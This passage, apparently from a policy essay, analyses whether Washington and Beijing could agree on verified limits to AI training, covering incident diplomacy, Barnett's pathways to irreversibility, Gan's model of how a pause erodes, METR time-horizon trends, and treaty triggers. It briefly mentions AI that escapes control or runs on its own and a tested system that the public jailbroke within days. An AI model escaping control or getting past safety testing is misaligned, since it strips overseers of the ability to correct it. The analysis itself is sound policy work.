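Washington strengthened this suspicion when it tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the leaders met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new curbs among the threats to a fragile improvement in relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls were unresolved when the leaders parted. Americans who favour the controls would answer that China's developers use advanced chips to compete with American companies and strengthen the Chinese armed forces. But a government that believes export controls are meant to contain it will probably suspect the same motive behind an American ceiling on training, unless the ceiling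 also requires the United States to give something up.

### Three readings of the response

An optimist can say that warnings work, but slowly. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Staff statements in July led to statements by chief executives in September, and by December Congress had three serious proposals. Even Trump, who was reluctant to add guardrails in September, accepted in November that some were needed.

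This reading has some support, but it assumes the warnings caused the responses. Analysts were already arguing in July about what a US–China dialogue on AI should cover, so the governments might have set one up without the break-in. The accord and Amodei's proposal are more clearly connected to the incidents, because the accord has language on intrusions and Amodei cites the incidents in his reasons. The diplomacy also became little firmer between September and November, gaining a broad but unwritten principle. That slowness is a serious fault if capabilities are growing as fast as Amodei thinks.

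The incidents may have been too mild to move governments, which had little reason to make large sacrifices after events that hurt nobody. A more destructive failure might get a different response, but this is hard to test because someone can say the same after every incident that changes nothing. The weak treaty that followed COVID-19 is also a reason not to expect much from severity alone.

Amodei's forecast gives a rough date for testing the view that AI warnings have so far been too mild to move governments. He feared that agents would become able, between March and September 2027, to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If they do, and some of them cause that damage, governments will have had a larger shock. A binding, verified limit afterwards would suggest that the earlier warnings were too mild. If governments respond instead with another hotline and a round of spending on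 AI defences, that would be strong evidence against this view.

The remaining possibility is that rival governments respond to warnings by accepting only measures that leave their relative position unchanged. The record of 2026 fits this well. Rivals can warn each other about accidents without losing their place in the race, and a voluntary audit doesn't stop a company from training its next model. When Washington did act on computing power, the most obvious thing to limit, it restricted China's supply instead of offering a limit on both countries. The companies behaved similarly, warning of catastrophe while giving Chinese competition as a reason to keep building.

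Rivalry is only part of the explanation. The Trump administration preferred self-regulation to law at home for commercial and ideological reasons, as well as from a wish to beat China. Axios called the construction of AI data centres the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and its investors would resist a slowdown even if China had no AI industry. Another administration might regulate American companies even if relations with Beijing stayed the same.

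Of the three explanations, rivalry best accounts for the lack of mutual limits. Slowness better explains the record on incident reporting, where the two governments' interests overlap, and the evidence is too thin to rule out mildness. The next steps in the dialogue should help distinguish between them. Written definitions of a serious incident and named officials at each end of the channel would show that the September promises were more than an announcement. But the governments could take both steps without either moving closer to a limit on training. Moving closer would require one government to offer to give up something its own companies or armed forces want, and neither publicly did so in 2026.

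## How long an agreement stays possible

Washington and Beijing could still agree on limits later. But if they wait until evidence convinces them both, they must then have enough time to negotiate an agreement and set up verification before the point of no return.

If states negotiate a treaty and then prepare to verify it, they must finish both steps between the arrival of the evidence and the point of no return. Suppose that period is 18 months, negotiation takes 6 months, and inspectors need 24 months to get ready. The states would need 30 months. Preparing the inspections during the negotiations would cut this to 24 months, which is still too long. If they had started preparing the inspections a year before the evidence arrived, they would finish 6 months before the point of no return.

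### Why the window can close unseen

Kingdon's policy window opens when a shock makes leaders pay attention. That window might not overlap with the period in which limits on AI would still work.

Suppose the evidence that convinces both governments is an AI system that can do the work of a whole research laboratory. Few demonstrations would be more persuasive, but the developer could already be using the system to design stronger ones, and no rival could be sure that every copy was under control. W would then be zero or less, because limits would have stopped working by the time leaders started paying attention. W also starts only when the more sceptical government is convinced, since an agreement needs both.

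In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the MIRI draft treaty, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. But many people who would rather wait doubt that there is a cliff.

### Barnett's pathways

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He works at MIRI and uses its draft treaty as his model of restraint. He identifies 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

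| Barnett's rating | Chips | Limits on training | Dangerous models | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring | | | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |
| Difficult to reverse | Untracked existing chips; untracked new production | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
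| Almost impossible to reverse | | More efficient algorithms; new methods | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can run on its own | |

Chips are fairly easy to track for now, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centres. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, smugglers avoid leaving records, and a government that expects a ban has reason to stockpile them. Even if untracked chips remain a tiny share of the total, there could be enough of them for one forbidden training run.

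More efficient algorithms weaken a ceiling on training even if every chip is accounted for. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At the slowest of these rates, which the MIRI draft assumes, the computation needed to match a training run at the draft's ceiling would fall below the range that inspectors monitor in a little over four years. At 60-fold, this would take less than 14 months. Governments can restrict further research, but people would still know the methods already discovered.

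Dangerous models are hard to contain because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the trained model. The weights of the largest openly available models fill about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted every copy would have no accepted way of proving it. Once a dangerous model had been trained, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones, and someone might have moved copies elsewhere before the inspectors arrived.

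Political dependence builds up more slowly. Once hospitals, armies and investors rely on AI and expect it to keep improving, everyone sees more to lose from limits. Barnett thinks a ban would be easier to accept if people could keep using existing systems. He considers a state's refusal to admit inspectors reversible. A government can change its mind overnight, but there is no guarantee that it will.

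These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but the technical ones are hard to dispute, because nobody can recall a published algorithm or a copied model. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model is less clear. It includes any system that can substantially help to build one capable of catastrophe, and he doesn't say how much help is substantial. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Barnett treats existing systems as safe to keep running, but some of them may already meet a strict reading of his definition.

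### How an honest pause weakens

An agreement could also become unstable while both sides obeyed it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Both countries stop developing stronger models, so the gap between them stays the same. Both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months.
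2. Suppose the follower secretly resumes work. It advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's ideas, which at first supply 81 percent of its progress. There is less to absorb as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it started only 6 months behind.
3. Those 12 months are the leader's time to notice and respond. If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has four times the computing power and catches up in 8.6 months. After two years it catches up in 5.7 months.
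4. The less time the leader has to respond, the more intensive monitoring must be to have the same chance of catching a breakout in time.
5. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Once the necessary monitoring costs more than that, the agreement fails, even though nobody has cheated and the visible gap hasn't changed.

In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a race is worth 1, and a breakout that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1, or about 2.5, so it offers no gain over cooperation. At the start of the pause, monitoring good enough for this costs each country about 0.86. That is less than the 1.5 that cooperation adds over the race, so both accept it. By month 24, the same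 chance of detection costs 1.8 and both refuse. They stop being willing 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls to 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
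| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous for both countries, so each has more to lose by breaking it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement doesn't break down at month 31.8. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

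The dates depend heavily on invented inputs. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, that a country can't stop cheating once it has started, and that a secret project by the leader would always take 12 months to become decisive. It treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the example the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. It counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out the fear of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

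Some of these choices make an agreement look easier than it would be. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 percent at the start would take six times as much monitoring, which would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, when the agreement is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Gan also tries the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of the danger, an 80 percent chance that a race ends in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower go ahead than restart, so its threat to restart deters nobody until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

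The mechanism is more believable than the dates because it requires little more than growth in the computing power that a secret project could use. Gan takes that growth as given, but a treaty could restrict new chips or keep them switched off. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would be somewhat longer than 12 months from the start and would no longer shrink. Without such limits, the five-year pause in Plan A would need much cheaper monitoring or faster responses than the example assumes.

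### Comparing the speeds

METR measures AI progress partly by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about 2.6-fold in five months and 100-fold in two years.

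The table compares that growth with how long some past negotiations took and how long Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect verification to take.

| Step | Time | Growth in task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl conventions, from accident to adoption | 5 months | 2.6-fold |
| Moscow–Washington hotline, from proposal to signature | 6 months | 3-fold |
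| First SALT agreements, from opening of talks to signature | 30 months | 320-fold |
| Pandemic treaty, from decision to negotiate to adoption | 41 months | 2,700-fold |
| Secure monitoring processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | 10-fold to 1,000-fold |
| New, more secure chips in general use | 2–5 years | 100-fold to 100,000-fold |

The largest figures show how hard it is to write terms today for the systems that will exist when the new chips are ready. They are useless as forecasts, because nobody knows whether the trend will last five years. The quickest negotiations in the table produced a duty to report accidents and a communications line, while SALT, which limited the rivals' own weapons, took two and a half years.

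States can make an agreement before the best verification technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, and that such access can often replace more sophisticated methods. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, though they would lose the AI services that ran on them. A frightened government can therefore shorten V by accepting more intrusion or greater economic loss, but it also has to persuade its rival to do the same.

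However, task length doesn't measure danger. A model that can finish a month's programming might be well controlled, while a weaker one with access to the wrong computers could do serious harm. METR's tasks also favour work whose answers someone can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

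*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) noted in a January update that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

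The growth rate is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a 10 percent change in either direction would put growth over two years anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold, instead of 100-fold. METR's first dataset, covering 2019 to 2025, gave a doubling time of about 7 months, which would produce only 11-fold growth.

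Companies' experience with real work may be a better guide than tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that METR's trend overestimates the length of tasks AI can complete at an 80 percent success rate by a factor of 33 inside OpenAI and 41 inside Google. If AI were improving at real work as fast as METR's trend, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks it is improving more slowly, which would make the delay longer and give diplomats more time. But the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic suggests they shouldn't count on that.

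### The cost of acting too early

A ceiling on training would deprive people of medicines and income from its first day, so states have to weigh that loss against the danger of delay. Scher, who favours a treaty, points out that the market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. One figure measures a market and the other a company's value, but governments would clearly be restricting a much larger industry.

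An early agreement could also set the wrong limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between checking that a rule is followed and knowing whether it works. Inspectors might prove that a developer used fewer than a given number of operations to train a model, and still not know whether the model was safe. Scher and Thiergart call training computation a highly imperfect proxy for risk, partly because developers can make a model more capable after its initial training. A low limit might therefore block a harmless model for designing drugs but allow a dangerous one trained with less computation.

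Terms fixed too firmly would also go out of date as algorithms improved, so Aarne and Petrie expect states to monitor and renegotiate technical thresholds. Each renegotiation would give states a chance to reopen the whole bargain, and the two governments would have to keep trusting each other, or at least talking, for as long as the agreement lasts.

If pauses can last only a limited time, states could also start one too early. Gan tests a slower version of the model, in which AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to get from automating software engineering to surpassing the best human scientists. In the slower version, a leader pausing alone does best to wait until about month 15, while in the faster one it does best to pause immediately. A government that doesn't know how fast AI will advance therefore can't tell from the model when to pause.

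Governments can generally correct an early limit more easily than a late one, because they can raise a ceiling that proves too strict but cannot recover a dangerous model after people have copied it. This is a reason to lean towards acting early, although an early limit can also do irreversible harm if it delays a medicine and patients die waiting for it.

### Building verification first

States could avoid much of this cost by building the means of verification now and leaving the limits for later. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking how a country uses its AI chips:

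- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The methods that depend on people need little preparation, but they may not work, because they fail if everyone involved is loyal or lies well. States could probably evade the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. Baker and colleagues want pilot schemes and tests in which experts try to defeat the equipment. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months to the agreement, so spending money on this work early could make an agreement last longer.

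Scher and Thiergart list the preparations that have to start well in advance, including tracking existing chips, building a data centre that both sides trust for rerunning samples of each other's work, and protecting model weights from theft. Barnett would add location trackers to new chips and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, so that most chips stay in a few large data centres. He considers the present cost of these steps relatively small.

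Some of these measures could still make an agreement harder to reach. Barnett would use export controls to keep chipmaking concentrated, but Beijing already regards American controls as containment. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that tighter controls might speed up China's own chip production, which would leave inspectors with more factories to monitor.

### Triggers that bind later

States could agree now on limits that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Monitoring would start at once, but a ceiling on training would begin only if, for instance, AI could do most of a laboratory's research. Governments that still disagreed about the danger might sign the same text, sceptical ones because they expected the event never to happen and worried ones because they expected it soon.

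The trigger would have to come well before the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that systems become dangerous at a certain task length and that states need six months after the trigger to put the ceiling into force. At METR's doubling time, AI would handle tasks about three times as long after six months, so the trigger must be no more than a third of the dangerous length. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible error in the human completion times could shift METR's estimates by a factor of 2.3 either way, and allowing for that would lower the trigger to about a seventh of the dangerous length. At that point many people would see no danger yet, and the leading state would have a strong reason to say that the measurement was wrong.

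Somebody therefore has to judge whether the event has occurred, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard that could be. METR had the company's cooperation and unusual access, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. If a treaty set its trigger at a doubling of the pace of progress, an estimate of between 1.3 and 3 times would not settle whether developers had reached it. A Chinese official with only the published version would have even less evidence.

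*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* asks when states should relax a limit that already binds them. It proposes four tests for the condition that would allow this: whether it tracks the real risk, whether everyone can see that the parties have met it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. A good trigger for imposing a limit would have to meet the same tests, and the first two tend to conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but does not track the risk. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments may disagree with its members or object to being overruled by them.

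States or companies could manipulate a count of harmful incidents, even though it looks more objective. The paper warns that someone who wanted to keep a limit in place could cause incidents on purpose. If incidents triggered a limit, a laggard hoping to slow the leader would be tempted to do the same, and a leader hoping to avoid the limit could hide its failures. Safety tests can mislead too. The paper describes a system that testers spent 3,000 hours trying to break. None of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases, but when its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

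The paper recommends that an agreement between China and the NATO countries set limits that bind from the start and last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The member states would have to approve the conditions, and if they couldn't agree, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A state could withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

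The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre, which took about that long. It is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. It is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study the paper cites. An open withdrawal is less dangerous than a breakout, because the other members know immediately that they may have to restart. But a binding limit would last only four months after a government changed its mind.

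The two designs differ most when governments can't agree on the evidence. If both must recognise a trigger before the limits start, either can block them by disputing the measurements. If the limits already bind, a dispute over the conditions for relaxing them leaves them in force until the five years are up. Having limits already in force is safer if the point of no return is close or invisible, but it requires a sceptical government to give something up immediately. A compromise would be to set a date on which the limits take effect unless both governments agree to postpone it. A government that still saw no danger could withdraw, but it would have to do so openly and give its rival notice.
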